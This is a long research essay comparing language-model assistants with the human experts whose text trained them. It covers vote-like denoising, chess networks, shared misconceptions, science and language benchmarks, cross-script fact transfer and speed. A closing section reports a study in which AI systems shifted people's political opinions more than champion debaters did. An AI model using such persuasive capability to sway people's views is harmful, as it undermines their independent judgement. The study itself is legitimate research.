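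This assumes that the lawyer's mistakes are slips, which the lawyer would usually not repeat on another day. The lawyer might instead have fixed false beliefs about a tenth of the law. The most probable answer is then always the one the lawyer believes, so the model's accuracy rises only to 90 percent. More lawyers would help if their false beliefs differ. If five lawyers are each wrong about a tenth of the law, independently, the majority is right on about 99 percent of yes-or-no questions.

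Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of this. If every expert is equally likely to have written each answer, then at temperature 1 the model can't beat the best of them, because its score is the average of their scores. At low temperature, the model favors the answers the experts give most often. The paper shows that this is enough to outperform every expert when a single expert makes random mistakes, or when several experts are each reliable in one area and guess at random elsewhere.

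The researchers tested the idea on chess. From a public database of about a billion online games, they kept only games by players below a certain rating and trained networks to predict the text of the moves. They gave the networks no board, rules or player ratings. To measure the networks' strength, they had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at three difficulty levels. If a network failed to produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game.

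The network trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at a temperature near zero. Both needed a low temperature to beat the players they were trained on. By Stockfish's estimates, lowering the temperature raised the 1000 network's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in the average position, but by more than 5 in some. Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that weak players often play sensibly until they make one terrible move. If different players blunder in different positions, few of them will make any particular blunder.

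A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. They found that players' choices of move varied less in the data with the higher rating limit, as this explanation requires.

There is reason to doubt that the gain always stops at 1500. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine versions of a program trained to predict human moves, one for each level from 1100 to 1900. The team reports that every version plays above the level of the people it learned from, and compares playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players. On Lichess, where Maia plays, that version has had a rating of 1582.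 Maia's training and inputs differ from those of the networks that play from move text, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Playing from the text of the moves doesn't impose that limit either. *CHSM8* (2026) reports matches between several chess networks, including its own, CHSM8, which takes instructions about playing style. CHSM8 finished about 363 rating points ahead of the network trained on players up to 1500, but only about 166 ahead of Chess-GPT, which is the same size and also works from the text of the moves. A network of this kind can therefore get well past that level, and the choice of training games is a plausible reason for the difference.

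The chess result is a problem both for the human-level premise as its defenders usually state it and for the weaker claim that every field has some author at least as good as the model. The lawyer-and-cryptographer model is consistent with the weaker claim, because some author is better than it in each field. The chess network, trained on players rated up to 1000, beat all of its authors in the only field they had. However, the researchers had deliberately removed the good players from the data. Nobody does that when training a chat assistant, whose sources include the best chemists who ever published. The assistant could beat those chemists in this way only if they made errors that other chemists of about the same ability don't make.

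Cunningham's super-strong formula is even harder to satisfy, because it compares the model with the best answer anyone gave to each question. A vote can't beat that on a multiple-choice test, since the winning answer is always one that somebody gave. Zhang and colleagues warn readers who worry about superintelligence that denoising is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

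### A hundred people who are usually wrong

A vote can produce the right answer even when most of the voters are wrong. Abreu and colleagues used their fictional world to test this too, with experts who each knew a random 20 percent of the facts and wrote just as readily about the other 80 percent. With 100 such experts, the model was right more than 80 percent of the time at low temperature, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

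For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer and 80 give wrong ones. But the 80 have many wrong answers to choose from, so each wrong answer gets only a vote or two and the model learns the right one. If just 21 of them agreed on the same wrong answer, the model would learn that instead.

The main weakness of denoising is that averaging can't remove mistakes many people share, and this affects chess as well. Maia still makes plenty of human-like blunders. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, according to Anderson and colleagues. Many players make those same mistakes in the same position.

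Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the difference between scattered and shared errors directly. He trained small networks on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some versions the errors were random, and in others they all followed one consistent false rule. He then measured

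- share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the total probability of all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce)

so that a network which merely copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent.

With random errors, a network with 86 million parameters scored 59 percent. With a consistent false rule it scored about 49 percent, and networks with up to 3 billion parameters also stayed at about 50. The network's preference then depended on frequency. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, it preferred the false answer in 72 percent of comparisons, and when 80 percent did, in 90 percent. The correct answer kept a small advantage under only one false rule, which spoiled just the first multiplication in each solution. Krestnikov says it is still an open question which properties of a rule make the difference.

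The 59 percent figure suggests that training does little to favour the truth beyond reflecting how often each answer appears. Krestnikov also criticises the usual test, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. When wrong answers scatter, each has a low probability, so the correct one can win the comparison even if the network has no preference for it. He is right that this isn't a preference for truth. But denoising relies on this scattering, because a program that takes the most probable answer doesn't need the correct one to have a majority.

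These results come from one author's work on very small models, but larger models have made shared errors too, for example on Lin and colleagues' questions, where the popular answer is wrong. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compares people and language models on 28 statements about autism. The human participants endorsed myths about 36 percent of the time, while GPT-4, the best of the models, had an error rate of about 42 percent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current assistants. Still, the participants were not a panel of specialists, and they beat the model most clearly on myths about autistic people's feelings and schooling.

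About a fifth of those participants were close to someone with autism, and the study suggests that this contact may have helped them. If so, they knew something from experience that people seldom write down. Cunningham also addresses this case, showing that when people record only some of what they have observed, a machine that learns from their records will generally do worse than they do on the rest.

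### When the wrong people write the most

Skill selection can succeed despite shared misconceptions, as long as the people who hold them don't write much. It has a different weakness, which is that it depends on specialists writing enough of the text on their own fields. In the invented example, if they wrote only 20 percent of that text, the model would be right 42 percent of the time and both people would beat it. The product in Theorem 2.1 would be −0.36.

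Cunningham expects this to happen with conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, where the people who talk most may be the least accurate. His example is astrology. In October 2023 he asked GPT-4 for some characteristics of Virgos, and it listed them as though they were facts. Most people who write about these characteristics believe in astrology, and astronomers rarely have reason to discuss them.

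A model could avoid this trap if it learned which sources to trust and gave them more weight than their numbers alone would. The evidence for this is mixed. For *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on invented documents that supported a false claim, and varied how credible the people and institutions in them seemed. This made little difference to how firmly the models came to believe the claim. Consistency between the documents and direct repetition of the claim mattered more. But the paper also cites earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues which suggests that models can learn during training to trust reliable-looking documents more.

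Models have trouble favoring the more reliable source even when they are given both. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gives a model one reliable and one unreliable document, warns it about untrustworthy sources, and asks for a factual summary. None of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, consistently favored the reliable document, though those that reason at length before answering came much closer than the others.

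Asking a model the same question many times and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem either. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tried this on five benchmarks where answers are hard to check. Even with 25 times the compute of a single answer, voting didn't consistently improve accuracy, probably because the samples come from one model and share its mistakes. If the model learned a misconception from its training text, its samples will all tend to repeat it, whereas a hundred independent people might not.

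### From invented facts to an actual assistant

The experiments in the fictional world are good evidence that these mechanisms can work, but they show little about how much of an assistant's ability comes from them. The facts are all of one simple kind, and a model can learn each separately. Nearly all real expertise involves more than recalling facts, and a lawyer who has memorised every statute may still give poor advice. The simulated experts also contribute equal amounts of text and write in the same few sentence patterns. In real text, a handful of enthusiasts may write more than a whole profession, and each field has its own vocabulary and its own standards for a good answer. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is limited and call for tests in more realistic ones.

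Beyond chess, Zhang and colleagues found that several language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures. But this compares each model with itself at another temperature, and a model can improve on its own more random answers much more easily than it can outdo the people who wrote the training text.

The chess networks and the fictional-world models had no Assistant character to play. Training a model to play one could help selection by changing g, the weight that the model gives to each kind of author. The prompt about Professor Smith presumably worked this way, by making the model continue as a better-informed writer would. If post-training as a helpful and accurate Assistant has the same effect on every question, it might raise the weight on the lawyer from 80 percent to, say, 95. The model would then be right about law 87 percent of the time, even at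 temperature 1.

Cunningham points out that it could also do the reverse. Developers have trained models on answers written by paid raters, most of whom were not experts in the subjects they wrote about. This greatly improves results on most benchmarks, but it also teaches the model to predict what a particular group of nonexperts would write. He thinks the model may then make less use of what only a specialist would know. If so, the training that gives the Assistant its helpful manner would also take away some of the lawyer's 90 percent.

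## How far does an assistant's range of fields and languages exceed one person's?

The lawyer and the cryptographer in the invented example had one field each, and most real experts aren't much broader. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2009) traces this to the growth of knowledge. As technology advances, each generation of inventors may have more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors can study for longer or learn a narrower field, but both make them less inventive on their own, so they come to rely more on teams. In a 2005 working paper, Jones tested six predictions of the theory on data about individual inventors and found evidence consistent with each. The theory would also explain why doctorates have been getting longer and why academics increasingly collaborate.

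The forum post *Against the Burden of Knowledge* objects that a new theory can make old learning unnecessary. This can reduce the effort of reaching the frontier in one field, but it doesn't make anyone broader. The astronomers who improved on Copernicus replaced his circular orbits with ellipses, and they didn't need Ptolemy's older model of the planets, with its elaborate system of circles upon circles, to do it. Chemists can likewise ignore alchemy, but they still have to learn chemistry, and skipping alchemy doesn't teach them another field such as tax law.

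Reading time also limits a person's breadth. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for seventy years, would get through about 3 billion words. Cunningham cites a count that found 35 million words of Catalan in GPT-3's training data, about 0.02 percent of the whole. That implies a total of roughly 175 billion words, or nearly sixty of these lifetimes, and developers have used much larger collections since. The comparison exaggerates the difference in knowledge, though, because people learn far more from each word. A student can become a competent chemist after reading a tiny fraction of the chemistry in a training set.

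The limit for languages is harder to establish, since most reports of great polyglots are anecdotes. The usual example is Giuseppe Mezzofanti, an Italian cardinal who died in 1849 and is commonly credited with speaking about thirty languages well. Thirty is a generous estimate, because his reputation rests on the accounts of visitors who talked with him, and chatting with a visitor requires much less command of a language than explaining a tax rule.

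### Scientists outside their own science

GPQA is one of the few tests designed to measure how well specialists do outside their own field. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the design. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 difficult four-choice questions. Other people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field then tried to answer them. So did highly skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on average.

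The experts got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting problems that they identified afterwards. The outsiders got 34 percent. Someone who guessed every answer would get 25 percent, so it helps to correct for guessing. If a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

- score = k + (1 − k) / 4

and the outsiders did about as well as people who knew 12 percent of the answers. A trained mind and a search engine were worth very little in somebody else's science.

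Developers now mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a harder 198-question subset. GPT-4 got 39 percent when the benchmark came out. The software company Vellum reports 96.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

| Who answered | Questions | Score | Share known, after correcting for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled outsiders with the web | All 448 | 34% | 12% |
| Experts in their own field | All 448 | 65% | 53% |
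| GPT-4 | Diamond | 39% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Diamond | 96% | 95% |

The experts' 65 percent in the table comes from the full set of questions and Astra's score comes from Diamond, so the 31-point gap between them is not a fair comparison. Diamond contains only questions that both expert checkers got right and most outsiders got wrong, so those experts scored 100 percent on it by construction. On a second attempt they would presumably score lower, because some of their right answers were lucky, but still above 65 percent. *All evaluations*, by Artificial Analysis, mistakenly gives the full-set human scores, 65 and 34 percent, as scores on Diamond.

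It is therefore unsettled whether Astra knows more physics than a physicist, but there is little doubt that it outscores any one scientist on the whole test. If the three sciences had equal shares of the questions, a chemist who got 65 percent in chemistry and 34 percent in each of the other two would average 44 percent. Astra is far ahead by the best-single-person standard, unless much of its score comes from questions that were in its training data.

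### An exam by many specialists

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) covers many more fields. Specialists from around the world contributed 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, including mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. The questions are multiple-choice or short-answer, and some involve images. Each has a definite answer that a grader can check but that nobody could quickly find online. The best models did badly when the exam came out.

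They do much better now. With access to tools such as web search, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0 percent and GPT-6 Astra 57.2 percent, according to Vellum, so the GPQA record holder isn't the best on this exam. Two slightly older Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, score about 64 percent.

A single human score for the whole exam would not be very informative, because the subjects differ so much. If the exam had forty subjects of equal size, a specialist who got every question right in one subject and none in the others would score 2.5 percent. A well-read person would do better, but it is hard to imagine anyone getting near 60 percent.

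The people who wrote the exam, however, know every answer between them, because each question came from somebody who had a solution. Comparing a model with that group is roughly the same as comparing it with the best person for each question. By that standard, even the best of these models misses more than a third of the exam, a much larger shortfall than the Assistant's against the invented office of specialists.

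### Easy questions and hard ones

Both tests consist of closed questions, in which somebody has already noticed a problem, stated it clearly and made sure that it has a solution. Clients seldom do any of this for their lawyers, who use much of their judgement doing it themselves. A good score in chemistry also doesn't show that a model could run an experiment, notice that the mixture is the wrong colour and work out why.

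Cunningham thinks most human knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it to make judgements but can't consciously state it. He expects a model to pick up some of this knowledge by learning to predict people's judgements. But an exam can contain only what its writers could put into words, which is also the part of their knowledge that a model could most easily have learned from text. So a written exam probably overstates a language model's ability relative to a working chemist's.

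A model that is accurate on single questions can also be unreliable on long jobs. If a job takes twenty steps and a model gets each one right 96 percent of the time but never corrects its errors, it will finish without a mistake only 44 percent of the time.

Besides miscounting the letters in a word, assistants have got simple school arithmetic wrong. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models on three benchmarks, including one of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay sixteen eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each, so she makes eighteen dollars. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got more than 99 percent of these problems right in English when it could reason before answering. With reasoning turned off, it got about 58 percent of them right, but about 68 percent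 on a multiple-choice test of university subjects with up to ten options per question.

Some of these failures may reflect how a model answers more than what it can do. Gemma 4 E4B, one of Google's small open models, scored about 22 percent on the school problems in English, while an older Gemma of similar size scored 86 percent. The newer model probably tended to answer without writing out the steps, since it's unlikely to have lost the ability to subtract.

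ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like worlds that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's March 2026 paper, reported that people can solve all of these worlds, while the best model scored below 1 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 percent in July. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation measured 62.7 percent with its standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's method of managing the model's context.

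That gap closed, or nearly closed, in six months, so any list of things that assistants can't do will probably be out of date soon. The two September scores are also a reason for caution about measurement, because they came from the same network on the same day but differ by more than an expert's and an outsider's scores do on GPQA.

### Twenty-nine languages

The academic test that Bajpai and colleagues used, MMLU-ProX-Lite, has the same 588 questions in 29 languages. The languages include Chinese and Spanish, which have an enormous amount of text online, and Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, which have very little. Here are the results for five of the models, in percent.

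| Model | English | Average of the 28 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.5 | 76.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.9 | 72.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.9 | 59.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16.9 | 14.2 |

A model can have an average like this and still do very poorly in a few languages. Opus 4.7 averaged 5.8 points lower outside English, a total of 162 points over 28 languages. If the whole shortfall came from Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, the model would have scored about 42 percent in those four and matched its English score in the other 24.

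This is less likely for Gemini 3 Flash. If it had scored only 60 percent in the same four languages, it would have needed almost 86 percent in the rest, five points above its English score. That's possible but not very likely, so its breadth across these languages is probably real.

Bajpai and colleagues also plotted individual languages against English. In nearly all cases, models that did better in English did better in the other language too, in a predictable proportion. The exceptions were Swahili, Telugu and Bengali on the school arithmetic problems, where the results didn't follow a single line. The researchers think this is probably because developers of newer models have worked on transfer to these languages in particular. They found no sign that particular languages are falling behind as models improve overall.

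People credit Mezzofanti with about as many languages as the test's 29, so the number alone isn't beyond human experience. The assistant differs in combining that many languages with many fields. Nobody supposes that Mezzofanti could have answered questions about genetics, law and engineering in all of his languages. The test also covers less than half a percent of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and most of the others have so little written text that a model's ability in them could be very different.

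### Who dubs Brad Pitt?

A model could do well on such tests by learning the same chemistry separately in every language. Translating the questions wouldn't reveal this, because chemistry textbooks exist in most widely spoken languages. To find out whether a model can use in one language what it learned in another, researchers need facts that are available in only one language.

For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) collected such facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve chosen languages. The German Wikipedia, for example, had an article about Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. A model wrote a question and answer from the beginning of each article. People then checked them, removed general-knowledge questions and added any context a foreign reader would need. Translating the 384 questions into the other languages brought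 the total to 4,608.

Models had to answer from memory, without searching the web. Goldman and colleagues then measured

- transfer score = (answers that are right in both the original and the new language) / (answers that are right in the original language)

so that a model which simply doesn't know who Meister is doesn't lose points for failing to transfer the fact. GPT-4o had the highest score, 67.0 percent, and Gemini 2.0 Pro had 65.0. So about a third of the time, asking in another language was enough to lose a fact that the model had just produced.

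Hints showed that many of these facts weren't missing. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model, had a transfer score of 62.3 percent. The score rose to 70.0 when the researchers named the language the fact came from, and to 75.8 when they gave the title of the original article. When they provided the article itself in its original language, the model scored 96.0, so most of its trouble was in recalling the fact, not in reading the article and answering in another language.

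The design assumes, as Goldman and colleagues acknowledge, that a fact is rare in a language if Wikipedia has no article for it in that language. But some English web page about film dubbing probably mentions Meister. If models learned such facts directly in the second language, the scores overestimate how much knowledge carries over between languages.

The transfer score can also err in the opposite direction, by counting unreliable memory as a language barrier. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, whichever language the question is in. When it is right in German, it will still be wrong in English half the time, so its transfer score will be 50 percent even though language makes no difference to its accuracy.

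Bajpai and colleagues avoid this by asking every question ten times in each language. They then fit a straight line:

- expected success rate in the new language = m × success rate in the original language

The slope m, called the HAT score, is 1 if changing the language does not reduce accuracy. With a slope of 0.85, a model that gets a fact right eight times out of ten in German would get it right 6.8 times out of ten in another language.

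| Model | Transfer score on ECLeKTic | Slope on ECLeKTic | Slope on academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0% | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 0.82 | 0.91 |

GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest transfer score in the table but a steeper slope than either Claude model. It has learned fewer of these facts and produces them less reliably, but its performance drops less when the language changes.

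All four models carry academic knowledge across languages better than local facts, and the transfer of academic knowledge has also improved more. When Bajpai and colleagues split their models at a training cutoff of January 2025, the typical slope on academic questions rose from 0.73 in the older group to 0.88 in the newer one, and on ECLeKTic from 0.65 to 0.75. They warn that newer models may have seen some of the test questions in training, which would exaggerate the improvement.

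### A barrier made of letters

Facts transfer unusually well between some pairs of languages. In tests by Goldman and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Pro recalled in Indonesian every fact it had recalled in German, but in Japanese only 23.5 percent of those it had recalled in Portuguese. German and Indonesian are unrelated, but both use the Latin alphabet.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested this explanation on five models that reason before answering, using ECLeKTic and a second test of local knowledge. After controlling for differences between the models, the difficulty of each group of questions and how well each model reads each language, they found that a shared script raised the chance of a right answer by 12 percentage points on one test and 13 on the other. Once they had also controlled for script,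 a shared language family made no significant difference.

Names are the likely cause. A Japanese name can have several spellings in Latin letters, and the model has to get from one of those spellings back to the characters it saw in training. To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues started the model's reasoning with the key name in its original script. For the largest Qwen model they tested, this raised accuracy on questions that crossed scripts from 26.1 to 28.6 percent and left accuracy on the other questions at 32.7 percent, which closed more than a third of the gap. In tests by Bajpai and colleagues, script made no such difference on academic questions, which makes sense because a question about mosaicism in cells, for example, doesn't depend on how a name is spelled.

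Models can get around part of the barrier by switching languages. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) told models to consider where a fact probably came from, choose a language accordingly, work out the answer in that language and translate it back. This raised the share of right answers on ECLeKTic by 15 percentage points, compared with 9 for working through English and only 6 for reasoning in the language of the question, so the extra reasoning can't account for most of the gain. The models did slightly better when they chose the language themselves than when the researchers told them the fact's original language.

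We wouldn't expect this of a bilingual person. A German who knows who dubs Brad Pitt doesn't usually forget it when a friend asks in English, and doesn't have to think it over in German first. The network may contain a fact even though the Assistant it produces in English behaves like someone who never learned it.

The result with the article in front of the model suggests that a web search removes much of the difficulty. Bajpai and colleagues therefore consider recall without search to be of limited practical importance. But search creates another problem when sources disagree. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a Wikipedia article in English and one on the same subject in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. The facts tested were more recent than the models' training data, so the answers had to come from the articles.

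When only one of the two articles contained the fact, the commercial models generally found it, whichever language the question was in. Three small open models did less well, and gave the right answer 12 to 18 percentage points more often when the question was in the language of the article that had the fact. When the researchers added a contradictory version of the fact to the English article, the answers tended to follow the article in the language of the question, so someone asking in Korean and someone asking in English could get different answers to the same question. A person who had read both articles could tell them that the sources conflict.

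### Do the languages share their concepts?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features for "small", "petit" and "小", rather than storing them as three unrelated things. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, alongside others that were specific to one language. When the researchers replaced the feature for "small" with one for "hot", the model gave the word for "cold" in each language. This is better evidence than shared activity alone, because it shows that the shared feature determined the answer.

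Bandarkar and colleagues cite several other studies suggesting that larger networks represent more of their knowledge independently of language. But they also cite two that found script-specific representations, and they are surprised that such large models still have trouble with scripts.

The two kinds of result are compatible. The concept of smallness appears millions of times in every major language in a network's training text, so the network has many chances to connect the different words for it. A rare name like Tobias Meister may appear only a few dozen times, nearly always in German, and so may never become a shared concept. Shared concepts probably explain why academic knowledge transfers so well between languages, since it concerns things like cells, contracts and forces, which every large language has words for.

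### Languages with no common speaker

Cunningham suggests that a language model could in principle translate between two languages even if no living person speaks both, though in his article, last updated in 2024, he knew of no explicit confirmation. A tester can check such a translation without finding anyone who reads both languages, by having different people translate the same English sentences into each one. A machine's translation from Wolof to Nepali, for example, can then be compared with the Nepali version that a person made from the English.

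In 2022, Meta's *No Language Left Behind* project scored a specialised translation model on more than 40,000 pairs of source and target languages, using sentences that professional translators had put into about 200 languages. Nobody keeps a register of who speaks what, but some of those pairs very likely have no speaker fluent in both languages. A good score on these sentences doesn't mean that every translation was good, or that a chat assistant would do as well with the same languages.

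Even a perfect result would show only that an assistant's range exceeds a single person's. Two translators can already get a text from Wolof into Nepali if one translates it into English and the other translates the English into Nepali.

Cunningham's other example is Catalan, which GPT-3 handled fairly well after training on those 35 million words. Someone who read eight hours a day could finish them in under ten months. He infers that the model could answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could answer, because it was trained on so much more text in other languages. This is doubtful, since Catalan has millions of speakers, including plenty of scientists and lawyers, and nearly all of them also speak Spanish. The argument is stronger for a language with a few thousand speakers, who may include no specialists in most fields, but models also have the least training text in those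 languages.

The range looks most genuine for questions with definite answers that people have written down many times. The best assistants can answer such questions in more fields than any one person, and in a few dozen languages with little loss. For facts recorded in only one language, the range is narrower than a list of supported languages suggests, particularly across scripts. A chemist who speaks French and English knows the same chemistry in both, but the Assistant can do much worse on a field in one language than in another, so its abilities need to be assessed for each field in each language rather than once per field.

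## What does speed add to a character of human ability?

On most of the tests of range, a right answer counts the same however long it takes. Timing the answers makes the Assistant look less human, because it writes far faster than people do even when its answers are no better than theirs.

### Reading and writing rates

Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and Education Progress gives about 800 as the maximum.

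Most people type 30 to 60 words a minute and a few exceed 120, according to Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes*, which describes an online test with 168,000 participants. Composing is slower than copying because the writer has to think of the words. In 1999, Karat and colleagues found that average computer users copied text at about 33 words a minute but composed it at 19.

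Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* gives output speeds of 54 tokens a second for Astra and 52 for Opus 5. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so both models write roughly 2,400 words a minute, more than a hundred times as fast as Karat's users composed.

Models read even faster than they write. A model writes its answer one token at a time, but it can process many tokens of the prompt at once because the whole prompt is available from the start. The largest prompts hold about a million tokens, which would take an average person more than fifty hours to read. Longer prompts do increase the wait before the first word of the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that this wait grew proportionally more than the prompt's length for two of OpenAI's models, while two Claude models behaved very differently.

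Long reasoning uses up much of this advantage, because the model writes its reasoning as tokens too. Artificial Analysis (2026) timed several models on long tasks. GPT-5.5 took 11 minutes per task. Claude Fable 5 would have taken an estimated 28.5 minutes, writing about 139,000 tokens at 91 a second and spending about three minutes running tools.

Suppose someone wants a 10,000-word report based on 100,000 words of sources. For the Assistant, the table uses Astra's output speed and an assumed one minute to read the sources. In the last row, the model writes 139,000 tokens in total, as Fable 5 did for a long task.

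| | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, composing at 19 words a minute | 7.0 hours | 8.8 hours | 15.8 hours |
| Assistant, no reasoning | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Assistant, long reasoning | 1 minute | 43 minutes | 44 minutes |

Without reasoning, the Assistant is nearly 200 times as fast as the person, and with reasoning it is about 20 times as fast. Both figures probably understate the gap for a good report, because a person would also need time to reread the sources, throw away drafts and sleep. But a model's first attempt may need several rounds of correction.

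### Three kinds of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways for a mind to be far beyond ours:

- A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system.
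- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, adds that a collective superintelligence is especially good at work that divides into parts, and that adding members or organising them better can improve the collective. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice.

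The Assistant is closest to a speed superintelligence, but it isn't a clear case, because a speed superintelligence has all the abilities of a human mind and the Assistant lacks some of them. Its wide knowledge doesn't make it a collective in Bostrom's sense, because the many people who wrote what it learned don't exchange messages inside the network while it answers. Many copies of the Assistant working together would be a collective, but outperforming one engineer wouldn't make them a collective superintelligence. They would have to vastly outperform every existing system, including large companies and the scientific community. An Assistant that answers each question about as well as a specialist isn't a quality superintelligence either, because people can already give answers that good.

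### Can a fast ordinary mind solve hard problems?

Speed alone is arguably enough to make a character superhuman. Imagine an engineer of ordinary talent who thinks and works a hundred times faster than usual. She does a year's work in under four days. She can read everything on a subject before a meeting about it, and she can write ten versions of a design and keep the best. No ordinary engineer could match her under a deadline, even though each of her ideas is one that an ordinary engineer could have had.

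Thinking for longer doesn't solve some problems if the quality of thought stays the same. A weak chess player who thinks about a move for a week will still overlook plans that a grandmaster sees in seconds, because the weak player doesn't know what to look for.

A little arithmetic shows where each side is right. Suppose that every attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

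- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Speed lets a character make more attempts at a task. If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent after a hundred attempts and 99 percent after five hundred. Extra attempts don't help if each one has no chance of success.

The formula also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy when the attempts are programs that have to pass a test, but hard when they are legal opinions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that taking a vote among the attempts doesn't reliably solve this problem, probably because one mind's attempts aren't fully independent.

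### What happens when both sides get the same time

The research organisation METR tested this in 2024 with *RE-Bench*, which gave human experts and AI agents the same seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering. (An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a computer for running code.) With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With a total of 32 hours, spread over separate attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

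This result fits both arguments. The agents could try many solutions while a person was still reading the code, but they gained less from additional hours. The agents are two years old, though, so we can't infer from the result where the lines would cross today, or whether they would cross.

METR's later measure, the *50 percent time horizon*, is easy to mistake for a measure of speed. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve of roughly this form:

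- chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of 12 hours and b = 1, a model would complete 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks.

The 12 hours are a person's working time, and the model might finish the task in twenty minutes. A longer horizon therefore means the model succeeds at harder or longer work. Running the same model twice as fast wouldn't change its horizon unless a time limit had been cutting it off.

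The values for 2026 are uncertain because the tasks are nearly too easy for the models. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any of them, and small changes in the fitted curve can greatly change the estimate. A correction to METR's modelling in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

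### Persuasion at human speed

Neither METR measure shows how the same model would do if it had to work at a person's pace. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this for persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

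The opponents included 56 competitive debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This only reduced the gap to 4.1 points.

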